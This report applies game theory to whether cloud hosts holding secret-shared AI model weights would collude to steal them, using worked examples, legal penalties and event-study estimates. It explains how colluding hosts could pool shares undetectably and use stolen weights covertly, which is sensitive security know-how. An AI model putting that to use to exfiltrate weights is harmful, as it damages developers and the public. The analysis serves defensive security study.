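# Game theory of collusion between hosts that hold secret-shared AI model weights

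## How weights are split between hosts, and what the non-collusion assumption says

The weights of an AI model are the numbers, often many billions, that training adjusts to make the model perform well. Anyone who holds a copy can run the model without its developer. Many developers rent machines from cloud companies, and a cloud company that runs a model in the ordinary way holds the weights in its own computers' memory. *SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025), a security framework from Microsoft, treats weights as valuable property that a developer exposes to theft whenever it places a model on machines it only partly trusts.

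Secret sharing lets a developer use several companies' machines without having to trust any single one. The developer splits the weights into pieces, called shares, and places each share with a different company, called a host. One share alone reveals nothing, but the hosts can still run the model together. The protection fails if enough hosts collude, which means combining their shares outside the agreed procedure to obtain the weights. Cryptographers usually assume that the hosts do not collude. Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can be used to study when self-interested companies would refrain. Most of the theory on that question comes from work on cryptographic keys, databases and blockchains. Model weights are harder to protect in some respects because nobody can revoke a stolen copy, the prize may be very large, the hosts are few, and collusion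 may leave no trace.

### Splitting one weight

Suppose one weight is 7, and all arithmetic keeps only the last two digits, so 99 + 1 gives 0. The developer draws two random numbers between 0 and 99, say 62 and 81, and chooses a third, 64, so that the three add up to the weight (62 + 81 + 64 = 207, which becomes 7). Each host receives one of the three numbers. The hosts with 62 and 81 can add them to get 43, but the third number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99, so they learn nothing about the weight by combining what they hold. The developer splits every other weight the same way, with new random numbers each time.

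Real systems use bigger numbers. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023), a system from the Chinese company Ant Group, stores each weight as a whole number whose last 18 binary digits represent the fraction, and keeps the last 64 binary digits of every sum.

Recovering the weight in this additive scheme takes all the shares. In a scheme that Adi Shamir published in 1979, the developer can choose a number t, smaller than the number of hosts n, so that any t shares are enough. The developer draws a random polynomial of degree t − 1 whose value at zero is the weight, and gives each host the polynomial's value at a different nonzero point. Any t of these values determine the polynomial and therefore the weight, while t − 1 of them fit every possible weight equally well.

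PUMA uses a simpler method to reach a threshold of two out of three. It splits each weight into three numbers, as above, but gives every host two of them, so any two hosts hold all three. The lower threshold lets the developer recover the weights even if a host loses its data, but it also lets two dishonest hosts steal them, whereas the plain additive split would require three.

### Answering queries without assembling the model

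A language model produces its answer through a long series of additions and multiplications, with a few nonlinear functions in between. Hosts can do these calculations on shares of the weights and the user's prompt, using a technique called secure multi-party computation.

Hosts can add two shared values without sending each other any messages. Suppose three hosts hold the weight 7 as 62, 81 and 64, and a second value, 5, as 18, 90 and 97. Each host adds its own two numbers and keeps the last two digits, which gives 80, 71 and 61. These add up to 212, whose last two digits are 12, the sum of 7 and 5.

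Multiplication is harder, because the product of two sums contains terms that mix one host's numbers with another's. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) describes the standard remedy, the Beaver triple. A dealer prepares two random numbers a and b and their product c, and distributes all three as shares. To multiply x by y, the hosts jointly reveal d = x − a and e = y − b. These differences give nothing away, since a and b are random. Because x = a + d and y = b + e,

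xy = c + d·b + e·a + d·e,

and each host can work out its share of the right-hand side alone. With x = 7, y = 5, a = 12 and b = 31, the triple has c = 72 (from 372), and the hosts reveal d = 95 and e = 74. The four terms are 72, 45, 88 and 30, which add up to 235, or 35. The hosts now hold shares of the correct product, and none of them has seen the 7 or the 5.

PUMA doesn't need the dealer. Each host holds two of the three numbers that each value is split into, so the three hosts can compute all nine cross-products between them, each working locally. Each host then adds a random mask, chosen so that the three masks cancel, and sends the result to its neighbour.

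The curved functions take the most work. PUMA replaces GeLU, a function that language models apply after many of their multiplications, with simple pieces: zero below −4, the input itself above 3, and two polynomials in between. The hosts determine which piece applies by comparing shared values, again without revealing them. Every layer starts and ends with shares, and the model never exists in one place. The hosts send the final shares to the user, who alone combines them into the answer.

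Hiding the weights as well as the input requires more communication. In the drug-interaction system, the weights are public and only the input is secret, so each server multiplies by the weights on its own. If the weights are also secret-shared, the servers have to exchange messages for each of those multiplications.

### What the assumption says

The security proof for such a system shows that any group of fewer than t hosts, even if they pool everything they see, learns nothing about the weights beyond what the model's answers reveal. Someone may still learn about a model from its answers, and PUMA states that it does not defend against this. For groups of t or more hosts, the system relies on the non-collusion assumption, which is that they never combine their shares or the messages from which they could work the shares out. This assumption must hold even after the hosting contract ends,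 because an old set of copied shares still adds up to the weights.

Papers state the non-collusion assumption in different ways. PUMA is secure against an adversary that controls at most one of the three hosts. *MORSE* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a scheme for computing on customers' data across two cloud servers, assumes that neither server discloses anything to the other except what the protocol requires. The two statements are equivalent when two hosts are enough to recover the secret.

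Mathematics cannot enforce the non-collusion assumption. The hosts can compute with their shares only because t shares together determine the weights, and this same property lets t hosts steal the weights. No cipher can let hosts add shares for one purpose and prevent them from doing so for another. Each share is a file on a machine that its host controls, so t hosts can pool their shares by copying the files to one place and adding them. The service's messages and answers stay the same while this happens.

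The volume of data is no obstacle either. In PUMA's arrangement, each host lacks only one of the three numbers behind each weight. For a model with 7 billion weights, at 8 bytes per number, the missing numbers total 56 gigabytes, about as much as the hosts already exchange to generate 27 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

Most designs assume semi-honest hosts, which follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the data they see. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) audited 62 systems for running language models on hidden data and found that 55 make this assumption. A few, such as the three-server system in *Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025), also protect against a host that deviates from the protocol. But this protection cannot detect a host that copies its share, because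 the host sends no false message.

A developer can stop outside hosts from rebuilding the weights by keeping one share itself, provided that rebuilding them requires every share. PUMA notes that the model's owner can act as one of the computing parties. The developer must then run machines that keep up with the hosts' machines, which is part of what it was paying the hosts to do. If any two of three shares are enough, keeping one doesn't help, because the two outside hosts can still rebuild the weights together.

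### How papers justify it

Designers often assume non-collusion because it makes protocols faster. Das and colleagues point out that a helper whom everyone trusts not to collude makes the nonlinear functions faster to compute, so two systems with the same reported speed may depend on quite different trust assumptions. Papers usually defend the assumption only briefly. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) simply posits two non-colluding servers. *Split Happens* (2025), on training a model across two servers, calls the assumption realistic and consistent with earlier work, and adds that different parties host the servers independently. Independent hosting rules out a single owner or a single intruder reading both shares, but it has no bearing on whether two separate companies would agree to collude.

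*MORSE* gives more of an argument for non-collusion. Its two servers belong to rival cloud providers. Deng and colleagues reason that if one provider discloses its secret shares to the other, the recipient gains evidence of a data leak and can use it to invoke privacy law against the discloser and take its market share. They conclude that neither provider discloses anything, because each foresees this.

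This argument is partly right, because competing firms do have a reason to see each other punished, and a would-be colluder has to consider what its partner might do with the offer. But it treats disclosure as one-sided. When two providers swap shares, each holds evidence against the other, and whoever reports the swap also reports itself. The argument also leaves out what the recipient gives up by reporting. Deng and colleagues had customers' outsourced data in mind. Gaining a rival's market share may well be worth more to a provider than that data, but it may not be worth more than the weights of a leading model. Privacy law protects personal data, so a developer whose weights leaked would probably have to rely on contracts and trade-secret law. A share also looks like a list of random numbers, which makes it hard to prove who supplied it.

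Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make a different appeal to incentives in *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*, which presents a system called Talaria. They expect a cloud provider to follow the protocol because it is "economically and reputationally incentivized" to do so, since any detected tampering would destroy the customer trust its business depends on. This argument concerns a single provider. Talaria hides the user's prompts from the cloud but leaves the weights unsplit on the provider's own processors, so there are no shares to pool. Applying the argument to hosts that hold shares raises two difficulties. The first is that reputation deters only what customers can detect, and pooling may go undetected. The second is that Huang and colleagues assume the provider will follow the protocol but analyse everything it can see, and two such hosts could exchange shares while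 still performing every step of the computation correctly.

These claims are all informal. None of the papers states what a host would gain from colluding, what it would lose, or how likely that loss is, so a reader cannot tell whether the claims hold for model weights, customer records, or neither.

### Speed and scale today

PUMA was the first system to run a model with 7 billion weights using secure multi-party computation. In 2023, it took around five minutes to generate one token with Meta's LLaMA-7B. With an eight-token prompt, it took 200 seconds on three servers, each with 128 processor threads and a terabyte of memory.

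Progress since then has mostly been on small models. FuseFSS, which runs on two servers with one graphics processor each, takes 1.07 seconds to pass 128 tokens through GPT-2, a model from 2019, and 5.1 seconds for the larger GPT-Neo. These times exclude a preparatory phase that generates single-use random data for each run, 12 gigabytes for GPT-2 and 66 gigabytes for GPT-Neo. FuseFSS also treats the weights as public by default, so its speeds apply to hiding prompts and don't show how long inference would take with hidden weights.

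The audit by Das and colleagues is the best guide on model size. The largest model run under conventional cryptographic protection has 13 billion parameters, a record set in 2024, while public models have passed a trillion. The table lists the audit's published and projected costs for two families of protocol.

| | 7 to 13 billion parameters (published) | 70 billion (projected) | 405 billion (projected) |
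|---|---|---|---|
| Three servers, secret sharing: time per token | 164 s (at 7 billion) | about 27 min | about 2.6 h |
| Three servers, secret sharing: data sent per token | 2.1 GB | about 21 GB | about 119 GB |
| Two servers and a dealer: time per token, without preparation | 23–38 s | about 115 s | about 384 s |
| Two servers and a dealer: single-use keys per query | 255–419 GB | about 1.4 TB | about 4.9 TB |

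The projections for three servers extrapolate from PUMA's measurements at a single model size on ordinary processors, so better hardware and code could lower them considerably. But at 70 billion parameters, private inference costs between a thousand and a hundred thousand times as much as running the same model openly. Shamir's scheme is not an easy fix, since protocols built on it require a lot of communication, according to Li, Hao and Chen (2026) in *Scalable Honest-majority MPC for Machine Learning from Mixed Secret Sharings*.

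No company has publicly reported hosting a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) from secret-shared weights, and at these speeds such a service would have few customers. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed eight cryptographic protocols for running language models. Researchers had demonstrated only two on models of 7 billion parameters or more, and had evaluated none on a production service.

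Developers who want protection now can use trusted hardware, processors that keep a program's memory inaccessible even to the machine's owner. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) calls it the only pragmatic solution at present and reports a throughput loss of less than 10% on models with up to 70 billion parameters. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) reports a similar overhead, under 7%, and compares it with secret-shared LLaMA-7B, which runs at 0.0033 tokens per second. Developers who use trusted hardware depend on the chip's maker and on the chip having no flaws.

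Collusion between hosts of a frontier model is therefore a future problem, because the technology is not yet ready. The cost gap also affects the hosts' incentives, since hosts that assembled the weights could run the model in the ordinary way, which would be far cheaper than operating the service they sell.

### The game theory needed

This report uses one example throughout, with invented figures. Three hosts hold one share each, and all three shares are needed to rebuild the weights. If the hosts pool their shares, each gains $1 billion from the stolen weights before any penalty. This gain is the collusion value, V. A company with the only stolen copy would gain $3 billion. Each host makes a profit of $0.2 billion a year from honest hosting. The discovery probability, p, is 0.3. This is the chance that the collusion is discovered and traced to the host.

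A *player* is anyone whose choices affect the result: here the three hosts, and in some versions the developer as well.

A player's *payoff* is its total gains minus its losses. When chance plays a part, analysts usually weight each outcome by its probability. For example, if pooling gains a host $1 billion but carries a 30% chance of discovery, which would cost it $1 billion, its average payoff from pooling is 1 − 0.3 × 1 = $0.7 billion.

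A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. If two hosts keep their shares private, the third gains nothing by offering its own, so all three keeping their shares private is a Nash equilibrium. Pooling by all three is also an equilibrium, because a host that refuses when the other two are ready to pool forgoes $0.7 billion. All three would be better off if they moved to pooling together, so a useful standard for hosting has to exclude such joint moves. Incentive-compatible non-collusion is the condition in which no host, and no coalition of hosts, gains by pooling.

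Players make many of their choices in sequence, so they can try to influence later choices with threats. Suppose the developer announces that it will drop all three hosts after any leak. If nobody else can run its model, carrying out the threat would hurt the developer more than doing nothing, so the hosts can ignore it. A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* excludes such empty threats because it requires the players' plans to form a Nash equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, including points they never expect to reach.

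*Discounting* converts future money into its value today. The discount factor δ is the value today of one dollar received a year from now. With δ = 0.9, a dollar received in one year is worth 90 cents today, and a dollar received in two years is worth 81 cents. If a host expects to earn $0.2 billion every year forever, starting next year, those earnings are worth 0.2 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = $1.8 billion today.

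## What a host gains from stolen weights and what it puts at risk

Suppose two of the three hosts in the example are ready to pool their shares, and the third has to decide whether to join them. If it refuses, it keeps earning its hosting fees, an outcome we count as zero. If it joins, it gains the collusion value V, but with probability p it is discovered and loses L.

| What happens | Chance | Host's payoff |
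|---|---|---|
| The host refuses | – | 0 |
| The host pools and nobody traces the theft to it | 1 − p | V |
| The host pools and somebody traces the theft to it | p | V − L |

The average payoff from pooling is (1 − p)V + p(V − L), which simplifies to V − pL. A host that cares only about this average therefore abstains if

V ≤ pL.

The economist Gary Becker applied the same reasoning to crime in general in 1968. The condition is one-shot, meaning it treats the theft as a single decision and ignores anything that happens before or after it. In the running example, V is $1 billion and p is 0.3, so the host abstains only if L is at least $1 billion / 0.3, or about $3.33 billion.

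L must count everything the host loses after discovery, including any part of V that a court makes it hand back. The loss needed for deterrence also rises with delay. If investigators take three years to trace the theft, each dollar the host loses at that point is worth 73 cents today (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so deterrence requires a loss of $4.57 billion.

### Five uses of a stolen model

Both V and p depend on what the host does with the weights.

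| Use | Source of the gain | Can the host hide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Secret internal use | Better research, software and products | Yes, as long as its staff keep quiet |
| Saving on licence fees | The host stops paying the developer for a model it uses itself | Mostly: the developer sees purchases fall but not why |
| Selling a rival service | Customers' payments | Not with an unaltered copy, because the developer can query the service and compare the answers |
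| Sale to a third party | A single large payment | Perhaps from the public, never from the buyer |
| Use by a state | Payment, favour or protection from the state | Yes, and the state may help |

Secret internal use is worth most to a host that builds AI models itself, and the largest cloud companies do. *Anthropic IPO set to price at the top of its range* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described Amazon, Google and Microsoft as its "investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors" in the filing for its November 2026 public stock offering. A competitor with stolen weights could train its own model on the stolen model's outputs, a technique called distillation. Anybody with an account can try this through the public service, but the developer then sees the queries and can close the account. A host with the weights could generate as many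 outputs as it liked. It could also see the probability the model gives to every possible next token, which is more informative than the finished text.

A host can also distill the stolen model into a new one with different weights. It can then sell the new model openly and earn much of what it would from a rival service running the stolen copy, without revealing that copy.

Internal use becomes more valuable as AI does more of the work of developing AI. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic warned in an amendment to its filing that it might "imminently" reach its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a plan to have models improve their successors and a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails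 at this. A host that is also competing to develop AI might want a stolen model mainly for AI research, and sales figures would not measure the value of that use.

A host that resells the developer's model has less to gain from launching a rival service with stolen weights, because the service would take some customers from the host's own resale business. Cloud companies' marketplaces collect customers' payments, take a fee and pass on the rest. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) put sales through these marketplaces at about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

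A host that sells the weights to a third party risks exposure, because the buyer knows who supplied them and can reveal it later, under legal pressure or for money. The buyer also can't be sure that the host won't sell the same weights to its competitors, so it will offer less than it would for a sole copy.

The payoff table doesn't describe states well. A state can order a host in its territory to hand over a share, and it can promise not to prosecute, which removes part of L. It may want intelligence or military advantage, which have no market price. The running example leaves states out, so its figures don't apply to a host that a government can command.

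### Putting a price on the weights

No open market for stolen frontier models exists, so the value has to come from indirect bounds.

A host would not pay more for weights than it would cost to make an equally good model itself. The final training run costs less than many people assumed. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reported that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. A discussion under backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, adds that this figure includes the later stages of training, but that the claim covers only "most" models, so the largest ones, which are the ones a thief would want, may have used more.

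If a processor performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million processor-hours and cost roughly $140 million. This estimate is consistent with Anthropic's statement that training a frontier model can cost "many millions of dollars", reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

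But $140 million is enough to make an equivalent model only if a company already knows how. The figure excludes experiments, failed runs, data and staff. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), though this sum covers training models and running them for customers. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. Building the company had therefore used about $10 billion of investors' money, and customers' payments had covered the rest of its costs.

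An equivalent model may cost a cloud company with its own leading AI laboratory an amount near the bottom of the $140 million to $10 billion range, while a company that only rents out machines may have to spend an amount near the top or above it. The running example uses $1 billion, which is between the two.

The developer's revenue gives another bound on what a host could gain. Rijo puts Anthropic's revenue at $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $68 billion. In the first half of the year, its revenue exceeded its whole computing bill by $7.3 billion, or 45% of sales. A thief would pay to run the model but not for the research behind it, so its margin might be at least that high if it could charge the same prices. At a 45% margin, a host that captured 5% of Anthropic's sales would make about $1.5 billion a year.

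Even 5% might be hard to reach. Customers also pay for support, security guarantees and the next model, none of which comes with the weights. Five customers accounted for about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). Companies that spend that much are likely to ask where a competing model came from.

Anthropic's stock-market value, well over $1 trillion, is a poor measure of the price of one set of weights, because investors are paying for models that Anthropic has yet to build, while a thief gets only an existing model.

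The host also has lawful alternatives. It can license the model, distil it through the public service at the risk of breaking the developer's terms, or run an open-weight model, one whose developer lets anyone download it. The best open-weight models trail the leaders by some months. V is therefore the advantage of the stolen model over the best alternative, added up for as long as the advantage lasts. Suppose it is worth $0.5 billion in the first half-year and half as much in every half-year after that. The total is

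0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = $1 billion,

which is the V of the running example. If the advantage disappears completely after six months, V is only $0.5 billion. If it halves once a year instead, starting from the same rate of earnings, V is about $2 billion.

The evidence suggests that stolen weights lose their value quickly. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted curves to four measures of AI progress and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. It also found that the best score on Epoch AI's own capabilities index rose almost twice as fast in the most recent two years as in the two before. Developers also hold back newer models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's published data include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and that the November one scores well above Anthropic's best public model. Weights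 stolen from a public service may therefore already be out of date by the developer's own standards on the day of the theft.

This makes old shares less of a commercial risk. If a host kept its share after the contract ended and offered it for sale two years later, free alternatives would probably have overtaken the model. The weights keep more of their value for someone who wants to use the model in an attack, because a model that can do harm today can still do it in two years unless defences have improved.

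According to EconoTimes, Anthropic delayed the start of training on a new model for more than a month to strengthen its protection against weight theft, which shows that it considers theft very harmful. It kept selling its existing models, so it didn't lose a month's revenue, but it did give its competitors an extra month. The delay is better evidence of how much a theft would harm the developer and the public than of V. A thief decides based on profit, which can be far smaller than the damage a leak does.

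### What extra copies do to the price

Unlike a painting, model weights can be copied perfectly at almost no cost. After three hosts pool their shares, each can have the whole model, and the developer still has it too.

In the running example, a sole stolen copy is worth $3 billion, and each of three copies is worth $1 billion. Keeping the total the same is a simplifying assumption, and in practice the total would rise or fall depending on how the hosts use the model. If all three sell the same service, each can win customers by cutting its price slightly, and the price may fall until it barely covers the cost of running the model. The three copies together could then be worth much less than $3 billion. If the hosts use the model only for internal research, one host's use takes little away from another's, and the three copies together could be worth more than $3 billion.

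Nobody can prove that a copy no longer exists, so a host can't count on the number of copies staying at three. Any holder can sell another copy or publish the weights, and once they are published, the stolen model is worth no more than any other free one. A cautious host would therefore lower its estimate of V before joining.

### Contracts, customers and the law

The simplest loss a host risks is its hosting contract, worth $1.8 billion today in the running example. Multiplied by p, that is $0.54 billion, about half of what the one-shot condition requires. How well future contracts deter the host also depends on how long the relationship lasts and how patient the host is.

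Large cloud providers have much bigger contracts at stake. Anthropic has promised to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon's cloud business over ten years, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), and Rijo puts its commitment to Google's cloud at about $121.3 billion. Both figures are revenue, but if Amazon kept a fifth of its $100 billion as profit, it would earn at least $2 billion a year, ten times the $0.2 billion in the example.

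It is less certain that a developer would cancel such a contract. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026 and reported that this computing costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. A developer that dismissed a large host would have to replace the host's capacity at short-term prices, if it could find the machines at all, so the threat of dismissal may not be credible.

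The host's other customers can leave more easily. A cloud company stores data for thousands of businesses, and some of them would switch providers after learning that it had stolen from a client. For a large cloud company, this could be the biggest loss. Studies of what companies lost after past security failures offer a way to estimate it.

Hosts that collude to steal weights also risk prosecution. American trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because others don't know it, provided that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Weights that a developer has split between hosts should meet both conditions. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996, as amended in 2016, makes it a crime to steal a trade secret, to attempt to steal one, or to agree with others to steal one once any of them takes a step towards doing so. Hosts could therefore break the law before they combine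 any shares.

A court can fine a guilty company up to $5 million or three times the secret's value to the company, whichever is greater. That value includes the research costs the company avoided. If the theft benefits a foreign government, the $5 million figure rises to $10 million. Individuals face up to ten years in prison, or fifteen if the theft benefits a foreign government, so the penalties change the payoffs for staff as well as for the firm.

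If the larger fine is 3V and nothing else is at stake, the host abstains in the one-shot case when V ≤ p × 3V, or p ≥ 1/3. V cancels because the fine is a multiple of the gain, so the size of the gain doesn't affect the decision. In the running example p is 0.3, so the maximum fine of $3 billion is just short of the $3.33 billion needed to deter the host.

The developer can also sue. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, it can recover its own losses plus any gain to the thief that those losses don't already cover. If the theft was wilful and malicious, the court can add up to twice that amount. If the losses and uncovered gain total V, the developer can collect up to 3V, and the fine and damages together can reach 6V. A penalty of k times V deters theft whenever p is at least 1/k, so the maximum of 6V would be enough if the probability of discovery were at least one in six.

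A host would expect to pay less than these maximums. Its lawyers would argue that the weights were worth only about $140 million, the cost of a training run, which would limit the criminal fine to $420 million. The developer would argue for a figure based on its revenue. A prosecutor would first have to prove that the host supplied its share. If the host's assets are in a country that won't enforce an American judgment, the developer may collect very little.

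### When the host owns part of the developer

Some hosts would lose money on their own investments in AI developers. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting stock held mainly by strategic business partners. According to EconoTimes, a later version projects that Amazon will own 14.7% of the company's stock after the offering and Google 13.7%. Amazon also holds convertible notes, and Technopolis News calculates that converting them all would raise its share to 23.8%. Microsoft, Nvidia and several chip companies agreed to buy non-voting stock at the time of the offering. Microsoft's best-known stake is in OpenAI, of which it held about 27% when that company restructured in October 2025.

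Reports differ on Anthropic's value at the end of its first day of trading. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) gives $1.75 trillion, while Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) gives $1.3 trillion. The difference seems to come from stock that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) lists options and staff awards that would add more than a fifth to the total. The lower figure is the right base for valuing the Anthropic stakes because the projected percentages refer to stock already issued. It makes Amazon's 14.7% worth about $191 billion and Google's 13.7% about $178 billion. Amazon's holding would be worth more than $300 billion if its notes were converted.

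If Anthropic's stock fell by 2% when the theft came to light, Amazon would lose $3.8 billion on its holding and Google $3.6 billion. Either loss exceeds the $3.33 billion the example requires, before counting any fine, lawsuit or lost customer.

The stake can also deter a theft that nobody ever traces. A leak may cost the developer customers even if it never learns why, and a host that owns a fraction s of the developer bears that fraction of the damage. If D is the damage a theft does to the developer's value whether or not anyone traces it, the condition becomes

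V ≤ pL + sD.

The right-hand side is the host's exposure, the sum of its possible losses, each weighted by its probability. Here L covers only the further losses from discovery. For s = 0.147 and V = $1 billion, the last term is enough on its own when D is at least $6.8 billion, about half a percent of Anthropic's value.

Whether D is that large depends on how the host uses the weights. Publishing them, or selling a cheap copy of the service, could easily do $6.8 billion of damage to a company with annual sales of $68 billion. Using them for secret internal research might do very little damage, at least until the host's improved models win customers. For each dollar of profit the host takes from the developer, it loses less than 15 cents through its stake and keeps the rest.

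The people who decide may also give the stake less weight than the arithmetic implies. Anthropic's stock fell 13% on its first day of trading, from $111.50 at the open to $97.17 at the close, so a 2% drop would hardly stand out. Amazon is used to large swings in the value of this investment. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon made a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on it in the first quarter of 2026. A host can also sell its stock before it steals the weights, though selling $190 billion worth would take time and attract attention.

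A stake protects only the developer in which the host has invested. A smaller laboratory whose hosts own none of its stock could create this kind of protection by paying them partly in stock that they may not sell until the model is out of date.

### How the answer depends on the chance of discovery

The loss needed to deter a host is V/p, so it doubles each time the discovery probability p halves. The table lists this loss for the example's V of $1 billion and for a sole copy worth $3 billion, excluding any stake in the developer.

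| Discovery probability p | L needed if V is $1 billion | L needed if V is $3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $1.11 billion | $3.33 billion |
| 0.5 | $2 billion | $6 billion |
| 0.3 | $3.33 billion | $10 billion |
| 0.1 | $10 billion | $30 billion |
| 0.01 | $100 billion | $300 billion |
| 0.0001 | $10 trillion | $30 trillion |
| 0 | no finite amount | no finite amount |

A company can't lose more than it is worth, so its value caps L, whatever penalty a contract or court sets. A specialist hosting company worth $2 billion will abstain only if p is at least 0.5. Microsoft, worth $3.8 trillion in November 2026, has far more to lose, but at p = 0.0001 even the risk of losing the whole company would not deter it. A developer that chooses hosts for their low prices may end up with the ones that have the least to lose.

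The host also has some control over p, because it chooses how to use the weights. Suppose a rival service would bring in $2 billion with a discovery probability of 0.8, while secret internal use would bring in $0.5 billion with a probability of 0.02. A loss of $2.5 billion is enough to deter the rival service, but deterring the secret use takes a loss of $25 billion. If L is $5 billion, the host would lose $2 billion on average from the rival service and make $0.4 billion from the secret use, so it steals the weights and uses them secretly. Penalties have to be large enough to deter every use open to the host, and the most profitable use is often not the hardest to deter.

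Since pooling may leave no trace, a host that then uses the model only internally could bring p close to zero. At p = 0, pL is zero however large L is, so doubling the fine or threatening to end every contract would not deter the host. A host with any positive V would then pool unless it owned enough of the developer for sD to outweigh the gain.

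## Estimating what a host would lose if collusion came to light

The hardest part of L to estimate is the business a host would lose from other customers if they learned it had stolen from a client. Economists estimate losses of this kind from share prices. A share's price depends on what investors expect the company to earn, so the fall when bad news breaks is a rough estimate of all the fines, legal costs and lost sales they expect.

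### The event-study method

A share may fall on the day of an announcement simply because the whole market is falling. An event study removes that part of the movement. The researcher takes a period before the announcement, often 100 to 250 trading days, and fits a line that relates the share's daily return to the market's:

normal return = α + β × market return.

The slope β measures how much the share's return moves with the market's, and α is the share's average daily return when the market is flat. The researcher uses this line to predict the share's return on each day around the announcement, then subtracts the prediction from the actual return to get the abnormal return. To estimate the loss in dollars, the researcher adds up the abnormal returns over the chosen days (the event window) and multiplies the sum by the company's market value before the news.

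A hypothetical cloud company worth $1 trillion, with α = 0.1% and β = 1.5, announces a breach on a day when the market falls by 1%.

| Day | Market return | Predicted return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day before | +0.4% | +0.7% | +0.2% | −0.5% |
| Announcement | −1.0% | −1.4% | −3.4% | −2.0% |
| Day after | +0.2% | +0.4% | 0.0% | −0.4% |
| Sum | | −0.3% | −3.2% | −2.9% |

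The share price fell 3.2% over the three days, and market movements account for 0.3 percentage points of that. The remaining 2.9 percentage points amount to a loss of $29 billion in market value.

A single case is weak evidence. If this share's return normally differs from the prediction by 1.5% a day, it differs by about 2.6% over three days (1.5 × √3), so a fall of 2.9% could easily be chance. Researchers therefore average over many announcements. With 100 unrelated announcements, the typical error in the average falls to 0.26%.

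The method also measures only how investors react to unexpected news. If rumours of a breach spread a week before the company confirms it, a three-day window misses the part of the share price fall that came with the rumours.

### What security breaches have cost

An early benchmark comes from Huseyin Cavusoglu, Birendra Mishra and Srinivasan Raghunathan (2004), who studied 66 security breaches from 1996 to 2001 and found that the average company lost 2.1% of its market value, or $1.65 billion, within two days. But *Market Reactions to Information Security Breach Announcements* (Kannan, Rees and Sridhar, 2007) found no significantly negative abnormal returns, even after sorting the breaches by type, company and period.

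*What is the impact of successful cyberattacks on target firms?* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2018) provides a later benchmark, covering attacks between 2005 and 2017 in which outsiders obtained personal data. Shareholders lost an average of 0.84% over three days, or $495 million. The average loss was 1.09% when the attackers took financial data, such as card or social security numbers, and not significantly different from zero when they took only other personal data. The published version, *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2021), reports that shareholders lost much more from the theft of financial data than the attacks cost the companies directly. Investors seem to have expected further damage, and the earlier version partly supports that expectation, since it found that sales growth at large companies and retailers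 fell after such attacks.

Newer studies use more incidents. *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, 2025) covers 776 incidents at American companies from 2012 to 2022. The average company lost $309 million on the day of the news and $619 million over three days. Losses were larger when the attack was severe, when it was the company's first, and when major outlets covered it. The discovery that a cloud company had stolen a leading AI model would probably meet all three conditions.

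Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues covered the same years in *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* and found an average loss of 0.89%, close to the figure from Kamiya and colleagues. But they could not rule out that the true average was zero. For data breaches alone, they found a statistically significant loss of 1.3%, or $1.9 billion on average.

Company accounts offer a check that doesn't depend on investor sentiment. *How do cyber attacks impact corporate balance sheets and income statements?* (Mutallimov, Etgar Itzhaki and Moore, 2026) compares 338 attacked companies with similar companies in the same industries, from a year before the attack to a year after. The attacked companies spent more, took on more debt and earned less. After data breaches, they borrowed to pay for repairs and better systems, whereas ransomware, which locks a company out of its own files, mainly interrupted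 their business. Pooling shares doesn't interrupt a host's business, so data breaches are the better guide to L.

### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates disagree partly because they use event windows of different lengths. *The Sustained Negative Impacts of Cyber Incidents on Shareholder Value* (Mishra, 2026) describes an ISS study of 176 incidents between 2022 and 2024, each affecting at least 10,000 people. One day after disclosure, the companies were slightly ahead of the average for their stock index, but they were 2.6% behind after 101 trading days and 4.9% behind after 251.

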